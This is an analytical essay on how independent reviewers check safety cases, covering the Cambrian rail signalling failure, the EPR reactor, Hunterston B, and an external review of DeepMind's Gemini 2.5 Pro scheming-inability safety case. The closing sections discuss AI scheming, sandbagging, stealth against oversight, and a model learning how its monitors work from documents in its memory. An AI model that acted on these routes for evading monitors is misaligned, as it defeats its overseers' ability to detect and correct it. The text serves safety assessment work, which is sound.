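Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions still has to carry out the review. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE Systems and could have refused to approve the Nimrod reports, but it signed them off without reading them.

### Speed limits that disappeared on the Cambrian line

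The Cambrian Coast line in Wales has no signals beside the track. Since 2011 a control centre has sent each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed by radio. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the line's temporary speed limits. Nobody was hurt, but the fourth train went through a 30 km/h limit near Barmouth at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported a fault with the display.

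Network Rail, which owns the line, had set the limit so that people at a level crossing could see a train in time. If it gave them 20 seconds (an invented figure), a train at 80 km/h gave them

20 × 30/80 = 7.5 seconds.

In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) traced the failure to the previous night. The main signalling computer had restarted, as it did 10 to 12 times a year, and each restart wiped the temporary speed limits from its memory. A second computer should then have sent them back but didn't, probably because its database was corrupt. RAIB could not be certain, because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

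The second computer met a lower safety standard than the first, so its designers at the signalling company Ansaldo STS relied on a human check. After each restart, signallers compared the limits on their screen with a printed list before they let trains run. But one part of the software both sent the limits to the main computer and updated the screen. When that part stopped, the screen kept showing the old limits as if they were in force, so signallers could do the check correctly and still miss the fault.

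Suppose, with invented figures, that the second computer fails to send the limits after one restart in 1,000, and that signallers overlook a visible failure one time in 100. If the check is independent, trains run without their limits after

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000 restarts.

At 11 restarts a year, that is about once in 9,000 years. If the same fault also disables the check, it happens about once in 90 years.

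### How the assessor closed its most serious question

Lloyd's Register Rail was the independent assessor, responsible for reviewing the safety documents before a Network Rail panel decided whether to accept the system. Network Rail had not asked it to examine the detailed requirements for the second computer critically. Those requirements did not include a separate data route for the signallers' screen. Ansaldo's engineers in France had written the software requirements for colleagues in Spain, who probably did not know that the separation mattered.

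Ansaldo was also developing a version of the computer for a French high-speed line, and much of the Welsh safety argument relied on that project. Ansaldo said that the French version met its safety requirements but did not mention that its design was unfinished.

Lloyd's Register Rail noticed that it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version, and raised this in its most serious category of comment. Ansaldo replied that the product had no safety case because the French railway company SNCF had not required one. Ansaldo instead supplied SNCF's comments on a safety analysis of the whole French system. Five of these concerned this computer, and the French project had closed them all. Lloyd's Register Rail concluded that somebody independent had assessed the computer and left no significant issue open, so it closed its own comment.

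Ansaldo changed the design after SNCF had reviewed it. On the French line, track maintenance staff entered the temporary limits from a different site and would have had to check them after every restart. To avoid this, Ansaldo made the main computer keep the limits in permanent memory, which also happened to remove the danger. Lloyd's Register Rail did not know about the change. Ansaldo saw no need for the same change in Wales because it trusted the signallers' check.

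The assessor was therefore competent enough to ask a good question, but accepted an answer that did not address it. It could have alerted the panel by leaving the question open. RAIB thought it only "possible" that the panel would then have asked for more, which is reasonable caution because Network Rail had little experience with the technology. RAIB was more confident that a rigorous safety case for the product would have exposed the flaw. Hitachi, which took over Ansaldo, replied that nobody could have written such a safety case for a computer based on commercially available hardware and software. This defence is weak because the flaw was in Ansaldo's own program.

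A European certification body had also examined the signalling, but its rules did not require it to look closely at the second computer. RAIB has since reminded assessors to check how thorough another body's review was before relying on it. Stewart (2024), writing for the rail regulator in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, confirmed that it had closed the recommendation for a technical fix, more than six years after the incident.

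### The EPR's two computer systems

The EPR, a French pressurised water reactor, also relied on two safeguards that were less separate than they appeared. One computer system would shut the reactor down in an emergency, and another would back it up. In April 2009 HSE, which then regulated nuclear safety in Britain, told the designers, EDF and Areva, that this arrangement appeared "overly complex". In its letter, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), HSE objected that the same company had originally developed both systems and that they were closely connected. Less important systems could also send signals into the main safety system, whereas British practice was to let data flow only outwards from it.

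EDF and Areva claimed that the main system would fail once in 100,000 times it was needed, and the backup once in 10,000. Together this gives

1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion.

The usual limit for a claim about a single computer system was a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Sizewell B, where the backup did not use a computer, had claimed only 1 in 10 million for the main and backup systems together. Multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities is also valid only if they fail independently, and HSE's objections gave reason to doubt that. Testing could hardly settle the matter, because by the 3/*n* rule the designers would have needed 300,000 simulated emergencies without a failure to support the figure for the main system alone.

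EDF and Areva could not simply lower their claims, because their own study suggested that more credible figures would bring the plant's estimated risk close to or above HSE's basic safety levels. HSE suggested a backup without computers and pointed out that the EPR under construction in Finland had one. This was a strong argument under ALARP, because it is hard to call a safeguard impracticable when a nearly identical reactor is being built with it.

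Finland's regulator first raised questions about the EPR reactor's design in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. Several national regulators then compared their findings in a working group, according to the OECD NEA, an intergovernmental nuclear agency. In November 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators issued a *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, which stated that the original design did not comply with the principle that when a control system fails, the safety system that protects against that failure must not fail with it. The companies agreed to change the design.

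For Britain, they added a safety system without computers, which made up for lower reliability claims on the other two, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*. They also stopped other systems from sending network data into the main safety system. ONR, HSE's successor as nuclear regulator, concluded in its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) that the changes had addressed its significant concerns about the architecture.

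Areva objected in 2009 that nobody had questioned the reactor's actual safety. Areva was right that HSE had not shown that the computers would fail, but the designers had to show that the systems were reliable enough. By contrast, the engineers who objected to Challenger's launch had to show that it was unsafe. HSE also had time to seek changes, because the design had to pass before construction started in Britain. Changes were harder in Finland and France, where construction was well advanced.

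### Cracked bricks at Hunterston B

Each reactor at the Hunterston B nuclear plant in Scotland contained about 3,000 graphite bricks, which formed channels for fuel and control rods. Radiation makes such bricks shrink and eventually crack. ONR was mainly concerned that an earthquake might distort a badly cracked core and block the control rods from entering to shut down the reactor.

EDF's safety case allowed it to run Reactor 3 with up to 350 cracked bricks, and EDF had argued that the core could tolerate 700. An inspection in March 2018 found more than 350. EDF's predictions had not allowed for one cracked brick causing its neighbours to crack. EDF wrote in its *Hunterston B Update* (2018) that the reactor could restart but would stay offline while it worked with ONR on the longer-term safety case. The reactor stayed shut for more than two years.

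ONR explained how it examined the new safety case in *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020). Its graphite inspector asked EDF to update the predictions with cracks recently observed in Reactor 4, then compared the results with those of ONR's own advisers. EDF had meanwhile discovered that an earthquake would make the building rock, which its model of the core had not properly captured, and that the keys connecting the bricks could be up to 45% weaker than it had assumed. ONR wanted stronger evidence than EDF first offered about how many more bricks might crack during the earthquake itself. EDF estimated that up to 100 more bricks could end up with two or more cracks, in addition to 49 expected after six months of operation:

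49 + 100 = 149,

compared with 300 that it considered tolerable. In August 2020 ONR allowed the reactor to run for about six months.

After the reactor exceeded its limit, EDF raised the number of cracked bricks it considered tolerable from 700 to 1,331 and abolished the lower operating limit. A sceptic could call this normalization of deviance, as when NASA accepted more and more damage to its booster seals. However, EDF could explain why its forecast had been wrong, and inspections of three similar reactors that had run in the meantime matched its new predictions. It expected Reactor 3 to have 781 cracked bricks after six months, well below the new maximum.

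The sceptic still has a point, because EDF did not demonstrate a margin beyond 1,331, and the graphite inspector thought EDF's method was approaching its limit. ONR required another inspection and a new safety case before any further operation. In April 2021, ONR allowed both reactors to run for a final period of about six months before EDF removed the fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Hunterston B cleared for six months of operation*.

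This is a less clear example of a regulator catching a problem than the EPR, because EDF's own inspection found the cracks and nobody knows whether the control rods would ever have jammed. ONR demanded better evidence and limited how long the reactor could run on the basis of that evidence.

Unlike QinetiQ, ONR had the legal power to keep a reactor shut and a clear task, which it divided among specialists who read the evidence. It also drew on an independent panel of graphite experts, according to Utility Week. The Nimrod project team had never settled what QinetiQ was supposed to judge.

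### Queues at the Building Safety Regulator

Even ONR only samples safety cases, because it considers it "seldom possible, or necessary" to assess a whole one. If one of a safety case's 200 claims is fatally wrong, a reviewer who picks 20 at random has a 10% chance of checking it. Picking the most important claims improves the odds, but a reviewer who did so might have skipped the faulty computer on the Cambrian line, because it counted as peripheral equipment.

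A regulator with too few skilled people has to sample less or take longer. England set up its Building Safety Regulator after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. The regulator reviews safety cases for occupied tall residential buildings and must approve building work on them before it starts. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) published these figures on building work for April to June 2026.

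| Type of work | New applications | Decisions | Invalid or withdrawn | In progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tall buildings and conversions | 57 | 37 | 17 | 138 |
| External repairs, such as replacing cladding | 103 | 85 | 12 | 342 |
| Work inside tall buildings | 517 | 237 | 299 | 952 |

At 85 decisions a quarter, the regulator would need about a year to decide the 342 external repair cases, even if no more arrived. It had 280 in late 2025, according to its *Building control approval application data December 2025* (2025). Applications also arrive in bursts. Developers submitted 93 just before a new levy took effect on 1 October 2026, according to the regulator's *Building control approval application data*.

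Slow reviews can themselves be dangerous. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reported that approvals were taking 33 weeks. If each of the 103 new applications for external repairs waits that long, the buildings will together spend

103 × 33/52 = 65 years

with their defects, although owners can take temporary precautions. A thorough review is worth this delay only if it finds enough dangerous mistakes in the repair plans.

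Applicants cause some of the delay. Incomplete documents had led the regulator's Innovation Unit, which handles applications for new buildings, to reject 48% of the applications it had decided, according to the roofing trade body NFRC (2026). Hiring more reviewers would not fix those applications, though clearer guidance might.

The regulator has begun to send batches of applications to engineering firms, while one of its own officers makes each decision. Using firms adds competence quickly, but the officer needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with them, which the official who approved Montara's well plans did not have. The regulator now publishes figures on the people who work on applications, both inside and outside the organisation.

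### Who pays the assessor

A company that hires its own assessor can choose a lenient one. Suppose an assessor earns £50,000 from each review and expects ten more from the same client. If a serious objection brings a 30% chance of losing that work, it costs the assessor an expected

0.3 × 10 × £50,000 = £150,000.

Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases by paid consultants tended to give the answer the customer wanted. An assessor with the same customer has the same incentive, and motivated reasoning can lead even an honest assessor to accept a client's incomplete answer as good enough.

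RAIB reported no such pressure on the Cambrian project. Lloyd's Register Rail worked to a remit from Network Rail, the buyer, which is safer than having the supplier hire its own assessor. But Network Rail also had people on the project team and countersigned the second computer's safety report, so it had an interest in seeing the system accepted.

A reviewer can take money from industry and stay independent. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation recovers most of its costs from the companies it regulates, but they cannot switch to another regulator. Private assessors, including those who examine AI companies, could have similar protection if developers paid into a common fund and a regulator chose the assessor. The regulator might choose badly in a narrow technical field, so the developer could suggest several qualified firms, as long as it did not make the final choice or control what the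 assessor could examine.

### Successful challenges rarely lead to inquiries

After a serious accident, investigators question witnesses and read old emails to find out why a review failed. When a review succeeds, the designers change the design and usually nobody investigates. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 safety cases each contain a dangerous flaw and reviewers catch 80 of the flaws. If one of the 20 missed flaws causes an accident, there will be one inquiry, and it will find that the review failed. Anyone who studied only inquiries would conclude that reviewers catch nothing, although they caught 80% of the flaws.

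Regulators' own accounts can overstate what they caught. HSE and ONR wrote most of the record of the EPR and Hunterston reviews, and a regulator could count every change it demands as a catch, even a needless one. ONR's inspectors might have counted their challenge to the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor as a catch, even though ONR eventually accepted the original design.

The Cambrian investigation is unusual because it examined a failed review even though no accident had occurred. It depended on luck, since the first three drivers that morning did not report the missing speed limits. Regulators could study reviews more systematically by planting known errors in a safety case and counting how many the reviewers find, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

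They could also sample the most serious objections that assessors have closed and ask someone else whether each reply answered the objection. Lloyd's Register Rail had asked for an independent assessment of a particular version of the computer but received comments on a safety analysis of a whole signalling system. A second reader could have noticed the mismatch years before the trains lost their speed limits.

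## Do safety cases reduce accidents, and what can inquiries show?

Safety cases are expensive. By the end of 1995, complying with the offshore rules that followed Piper Alpha had cost the British industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). The reason for spending this much is that requiring safety cases should lead to less harm than another form of regulation would. This is harder to show than that safety cases do some good, because companies could have spent the same money on maintenance or better valves.

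### Too few disasters to count

Two North Sea accidents killed many people in the 1980s. The Alexander L. Kielland rig capsized in Norwegian waters in 1980, killing 123, and Piper Alpha burned in 1988. *The Cost-Benefit Hurdle for Safety Case Regulation* (Hopkins, 2013) reports a calculation by the risk specialist Robin Pitblado that two disasters in eight years might suggest another six in the following 25, but there were none after Britain and Norway introduced safety cases.

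If the risk had never changed, each of the two disasters could have fallen anywhere in the 33 years with equal probability. The chance that both would fall in the first eight was

(8/33)² = 5.9%.

This evidence of improvement is weaker than it sounds, because the first period starts with one disaster and ends with the other, which makes the earlier rate look as high as possible. The count also leaves out Sleipner A, a Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 without loss of life. Counting it as a third disaster raises the chance of at least two of the three falling in the first eight years to 15%. Pitblado himself thought the numbers too small to rely on.

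Waiting for more data would not help much. Suppose disasters happened once every four years without safety cases and half as often with them. A researcher using the usual statistical test would need roughly 180 years of records under each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The European Commission nevertheless estimated that safety cases had halved the risk of a major accident in British waters, and used this to support its plan to require them across the European Union. It based the estimate on injuries and deaths, which had fallen by half. Hopkins supports safety cases but called the resulting forecast "largely a guess", because most injuries come from everyday hazards, and companies with low injury rates have gone on to have disasters. He also quotes a 2006 study for HSE, which found "no direct evidence" that similar rules for onshore plants reduced the risk of major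 accidents. The researchers had not expected to find such evidence, because major accidents are so rare.

### Leaks in British waters

Oil and gas leaks are far more common than disasters, and a large leak can start a fire. According to Hopkins, the leaks that HSE classes as major or significant fell by at least half in the years after 1992, while minor leaks showed no consistent trend. If companies had simply become less willing to report leaks, the minor ones would probably have fallen most, so the improvement is likely to be real.

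Later figures show a continued decline. HSE's *Offshore Hydrocarbon Releases Down in 2001/2* (2003) counted 241 leaks of all sizes in 2001/02, 29 fewer than the year before. Major and significant leaks fell from 73 to 52 in 2011/12, according to HRreview's *Oil and gas sector improves health and safety record*. The industry's trade body, OEUK, lists 24 significant leaks and no major ones for 2024 in its *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025). Its total of 92 leaks includes 28 that counted only because of newer European reporting rules.

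This is the best evidence for the British system, but it lacks a proper baseline. HSE's leak records begin in October 1992 and the regulations took effect in May 1993, so nobody can use them to check whether leaks were already falling. British oil and gas production has also dropped by about three-quarters since its peak around 2000. That could account for much of the recent decline in leaks, but not for the earlier halving, because production in 2006 was roughly the same as in 1992.

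Several other reforms came at about the same time. The government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, moved offshore safety from the Department of Energy to HSE in 1991, and added new fire and explosion rules in 1995. For HSE's evaluation, researchers from Aberdeen University asked managers at 21 companies what had changed the way they managed safety. Nine companies said the safety case regulations had directly influenced them. Ten of the other 12 mainly credited Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha. Cullen had recommended safety cases, so some of those ten may have been preparing for the law before it existed.

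HSE also announced "evidence of a substantial reduction in risk". But its in-house study of risk used figures from a limited number of the companies' own safety cases, so the argument is partly circular. In such a study, the Nimrod's safety case, which gave a leak rate of one in a million flying hours, would have counted as favourable evidence.

### Norway and the United States

The United States, which did not require safety cases offshore, is the obvious comparison. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report—2* collects three estimates of fatality rates. In drilling contractors' figures for 2004–09, the rate off the United States was five times the rate off Europe. In oil producers' figures for the same years, the North American rate was nearly four times the European rate. Regulators' figures for 2007–09 gave a ratio of eight.

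Hopkins presents the regulators' data for Norway, whose system he considers essentially a safety case regime. Norway had fewer deaths, fires, collisions and losses of well control than the United States, but about twice the rate of reported injuries. Companies in the two countries probably reported injuries differently, since it is hard to believe that American work was much deadlier but only half as likely to injure people. Deaths and blowouts are harder to leave out of the statistics.

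The gap in deaths is too large to dismiss, but safety cases are only one possible reason for it. Platforms in the Gulf of Mexico are smaller and more numerous than those in the North Sea, boat traffic is heavier, and workers move between installations many times more often. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2010 that Britain had one inspector for every three installations and the United States one for every 56. With nearly 19 times as many inspectors per installation, Britain might have had fewer deaths even without safety cases.

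Countries also do not divide neatly into those with safety cases and those with fixed rules. *Regulatory approaches* (2017) describes American regulation of onshore hazardous plants as a mixture of prescriptive and performance-based rules. Britain's offshore regime also made some valves compulsory.

### What practitioners report

NASA funded the most direct attempt to find out whether safety cases work. That study, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill's *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), drew seven claims from publications and interviews, including that safety cases cover more than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer an efficient route to certification. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) cites the study for the view that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective.

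Habli and colleagues called the NASA study valuable but pointed out that it relied entirely on self-reports and on literature containing very little systematic research. Practitioners also can't compare their project with the same project done without a safety case.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, invited 45 people to take part, and nine agreed. On a scale from one to five, participants rated the importance of better communication and of clearer thinking about safety at an average of 3.86 each. These averages fit seven answers, so two of the nine probably did not return the survey. One analyst described writing down an assumption and then asking, "But do we have evidence that it is true?" Participants also worried that a manufacturer could leave out awkward subjects. Their biggest complaint was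 that large safety cases are hard to navigate.

Offshore workers told the Aberdeen researchers that they felt more confident now that each installation needed an accepted safety case. Such confidence is a benefit only if it is justified, and confidence in the Nimrod's safety case was not.

Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is "weak". They develop safety case methods for a living, so they had no reason to understate the evidence. They add that weak evidence does not mean safety cases are useless, and that most other safety activities have never been properly tested either. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work.

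Aviation software is the best example of a successful alternative to safety cases. Its standard requires developers of the most critical software to satisfy 71 fixed objectives. Rushby (2016) knew of no aircraft incident caused by mistakes in implementing a software design, but knew of several caused by faulty requirements. The 737 MAX later fitted this pattern, because its software pushed the nose down much as Boeing had specified. Rushby admitted that "we don't really know why" the previous version of the standard worked.

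### Where safety cases should help most

The argument for safety cases is strongest for new kinds of system, because nobody can write good detailed rules for a machine that nobody has operated. Rushby notes that the last revision of the aviation software standard took a decade. Habli and colleagues propose testing the hypothesis that a more rigorous safety argument would make little difference to the software in an ordinary aircraft's wheel brakes but would prevent accidents in an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself.

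A safety case also makes one organisation responsible for the whole argument and sets out the reasoning so that others can challenge it. The Nimrod's safety case wrongly stated that the hot duct was in use only during engine start, and anyone who knew the aircraft could have corrected the error. Boeing spread its description of MCAS across several documents, so people who might have objected to the design had no single claim to challenge.

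However, preparing a safety case takes money and attention away from other safety measures, and a bad one gives false assurance, as Leveson argues. The argument that safety cases suit new kinds of system, where fixed rules are least available, also has a weakness. Reviewers of such systems have no earlier accidents to learn from, so they are least able to notice a missing hazard.

On balance, requiring safety cases for novel systems is reasonable, provided a competent regulator can reject them. This conclusion rests on arguments about how people behave and how they use documents, because the accident statistics cannot establish it.

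### Judging with the outcome known

Because there is so little statistical evidence, much of what people believe about safety cases comes from accident inquiries, whose members already know that an accident happened. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing an outcome affects judgement. He gave people a passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely four possible outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. People told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who did not know the result. Knowing the result still affected people's answers when Fischhoff asked them to respond as if they did not know it.

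Other researchers have repeated the finding many times, including in a direct replication in 2021, though a 1991 review of 122 studies found that the average effect was small. The effect can still change a verdict. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter in case it caused a flood. Only 24% thought the precaution worth the cost. Among people told that the flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for not taking it.

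Knowing the outcome can change even experts' judgement of a decision. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. These doctors were doing much the same job as accident investigators.

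### Flaws in the safety cases of systems that never crash

Even a perfectly fair inquiry would still have a problem, because it examines only systems that failed. As an invented example, suppose that 750 of 1,000 safety cases leave a serious hazard open, and that 20 of the systems have a major accident over some years.

| | If open hazards make no difference | If open hazards triple the risk |
|---|---|---|
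| Accidents where the case had an open hazard | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Accidents where it had none | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

An inquiry into one accident would find an open hazard 75% of the time if such hazards were harmless, and 90% of the time if they tripled the risk. Finding one is therefore only 1.2 times as likely (0.90 ÷ 0.75) if the hazards are dangerous, which is very weak evidence that they are. Yet the inquiry's report would probably name the open hazard as a cause.

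The share of safety cases that are flawed is unknown but probably high. Haddon-Cave thought a significant proportion of the ministry's cases had the faults he listed, and most of the aircraft they covered did not crash. Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three safety arguments they examined, and they had not chosen any of the three because of an accident.

The objection applies even to the hazard that matched the Nimrod fire. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open, so even if every hazard, open or closed, had been equally likely to cause the loss, there would have been a 40% chance that the fatal one was open.

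### Evidence that does not depend on hindsight

The evidence against the Nimrod's safety case is stronger than it looks from these numbers, because it does not depend on the label. The claim that the dry bay had a fire suppression system would have been false even if the aircraft had never caught fire. The error also has a physical link to the accident, because a suppression system in the bay might have put the fire out.

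Warnings written before an accident are also free of hindsight. TEPCO had produced its high tsunami estimate before the flood, although Japanese courts have disagreed about whether it made the disaster foreseeable. The FAA forecast more 737 MAX crashes before the second one happened.

But investigators find warnings by searching old files, and a large project produces many warnings that come to nothing. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that a manager receives 200 written warnings a year and one comes true in ten years. The manager would have had to pick out that one from 2,000. To blame the manager fairly, an inquiry has to show that the warning stood out at the time. The warning about cold and Challenger's seals did, because NASA's own records linked damage to low temperatures before the launch. The case for blame is also stronger if someone else faced similar evidence and acted on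 it, as the owner of the Tokai No. 2 nuclear plant did.

### Better studies

Habli and colleagues propose comparing safety cases with competing methods. In their example, aircraft software teams would use a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log or the standard aviation paperwork. Researchers would measure how well the engineers understood the ways their software could contribute to an accident, then count software-related safety events over five years. Measuring understanding matters because it gives a result even if no aircraft crashes. Habli and colleagues concede that the study would be expensive and that no company is likely to pay for the same safety work twice, so they expect observing real projects to be more practical.

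Regulators could run a cheaper study with documents they already hold. They would take safety cases from installations that had a serious leak, match each with one from a similar installation that had none, and remove anything that reveals which is which. Reviewers would then check a sample of claims in each safety case against maintenance records from before the leak. Hiding the outcome would keep hindsight from biasing the reviewers, and including installations without a serious leak would show how common errors are there too.

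If errors turned up in 90% of the safety cases in one group and 75% in the other, as in the invented example, the regulator would need about 100 cases in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would take centuries for 100 offshore disasters to happen, but at the 2024 rate, 100 significant leaks happen in British waters in a little over four years.

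## Safety cases for frontier AI: which of these failures recur

Safety cases should help most with new kinds of system such as frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, described four kinds of argument a developer could make, including that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also discussed the idea later that year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety policies, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

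### What developers write and what obliges them

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines from 28 September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It also admits that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

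*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety case for a training run. After the training team finishes the case, another employee looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

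The dissent report resembles a counter-case, and a written objection is harder to lose than the dispute over Challenger's seals, which never reached the top officials. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI was also still putting the procedure into practice when it published the guidelines. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by its own staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

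OpenAI's main safety framework goes beyond what the law requires, but the company wrote it and can change it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting it in August. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models that the company has released and only in some cases to models it uses internally.

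Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the technical skill to examine these documents. But it said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and hoped to develop good practice with the companies. A British nuclear operator, by contrast, cannot restart a reactor until the regulator accepts its argument.

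### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument in detail.

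DeepMind assumed that the model had bad aims and argued that it lacked the ability to act on them. The argument focuses on two abilities, stealth (getting around oversight without anyone noticing) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who is watching it).

| | DeepMind's claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| What scheming requires | A misaligned model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness to cause severe harm | Published papers and a comparison with human employees |
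| What the model lacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these | Tests on stand-in tasks |
| Conclusion | The model could not cause severe harm, even if misaligned | Follows from the two claims above |

The logic is valid. If harm requires both abilities and the model lacks one, harm cannot follow. The structure also makes good use of uncertain tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that DeepMind is 80% confident that the model lacks the stealth and 70% confident that it lacks the awareness. If the two judgements are independent, its confidence that the model lacks at least one is

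1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%.

But if either ability were enough for severe harm, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both, and its confidence would fall to

0.8 × 0.7 = 56%.

Most of the argument's strength therefore comes from the claim that a scheming model needs both abilities. The independence is also doubtful, because sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly in tests, would distort the results for both.

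DeepMind supported the high standard for stealth by comparing the model with an employee. It claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, because oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. If Google watches its AI at least as closely, the AI would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to cause such harm.

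### What the outside reviewers found

The review team had six members from safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, which came to roughly four person-months for the whole team. They read the safety case separately before discussing it, to avoid influencing each other, then checked each step of the argument, made their own list of ways the model could cause harm, and wrote three counter-cases. They used Assurance 2.0, the method in which reviewers look for specific reasons to doubt each claim. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but had little other contact with them.

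The reviewers could not tell how much harm DeepMind was promising to prevent, because the safety case did not define "severe harm" and another DeepMind paper had left the exact threshold to society. They had to define the term themselves, as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or causes thousands of casualties. When a safety case leaves such a term undefined, its author can always answer a counterexample by saying that the harm was not severe enough.

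DeepMind also did not describe the system in which the model would work. The reviewers drew their own diagram of it, with 11 components, including the model's memory, its tools, the software that gives it instructions, and the people who approve its actions. DeepMind had mainly tested one component, the model itself. But a model that cannot work out for itself how its monitors work may read about them in a document that someone has put in its memory. Engineers made a similar mistake with the Nimrod, whose fuel and hot-air systems were dangerous only in combination. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

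DeepMind was vague about how long the argument would remain valid. It expected the case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but it named no test result or system change that would end this period early.

The tests supported a narrower claim than DeepMind made. The reviewers thought the tests were moderately good evidence that the model did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached the same judgement about situational awareness. DeepMind had also compared the model with very few people, whose results varied widely.

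DeepMind had itself raised at least nine of the reviewers' doubts, including the small number of people and the possibility that an AI could act too fast for its overseers. It was more candid about these doubts than BAE Systems was about the Nimrod's open hazards, but it did not estimate how much risk they left or explain why that risk was acceptable. Acknowledging a doubt without resolving it does little more for safety than listing hazard H73 did in the Nimrod's log, where the hazard remained open and unclassified.

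The reviewers had biases of their own. They set out to show that the model was not safe, as Leveson recommends. Bloomfield co-developed the method they used and co-wrote the guidance for the notation they checked DeepMind's diagram against. Some of their complaints, such as missing links between evidence and claims in the diagram, are as much about that notation as the model. The missing definition and the untested components would be problems in any format.

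The review took four person-months, but team members, especially those with the most experience in AI and safety work, had noted many of the main doubts after their first reading. The reviewers thought that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A short first check by experienced people could therefore save a good deal of time.

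### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

The claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm had the weakest support. DeepMind labelled the evidence for it "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy and offered two counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and the losses exceeded $460 million. In both cases a bad change passed the ordinary checks without anyone needing unusual skill to hide it, and a privileged system spread the damage.

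Knight Capital's $460 million loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it fails as a counterexample, but CrowdStrike meets the threshold. DeepMind could answer that neither incident was "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", the phrase it used in the other paper, but it would first have to add that definition to the safety case.

A better defence is that both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm. An employee who wants to cause a particular disaster has to find a weak point and avoid attracting attention. But if a careless engineer can get a disastrous update past the reviewers, a hostile one might submit the same update and call it a mistake. The CrowdStrike example therefore refutes DeepMind's general claim about human oversight, though it does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done the same at Google, whose controls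 may be better. DeepMind could narrow its claim to those controls, but would then need evidence of how well they work.

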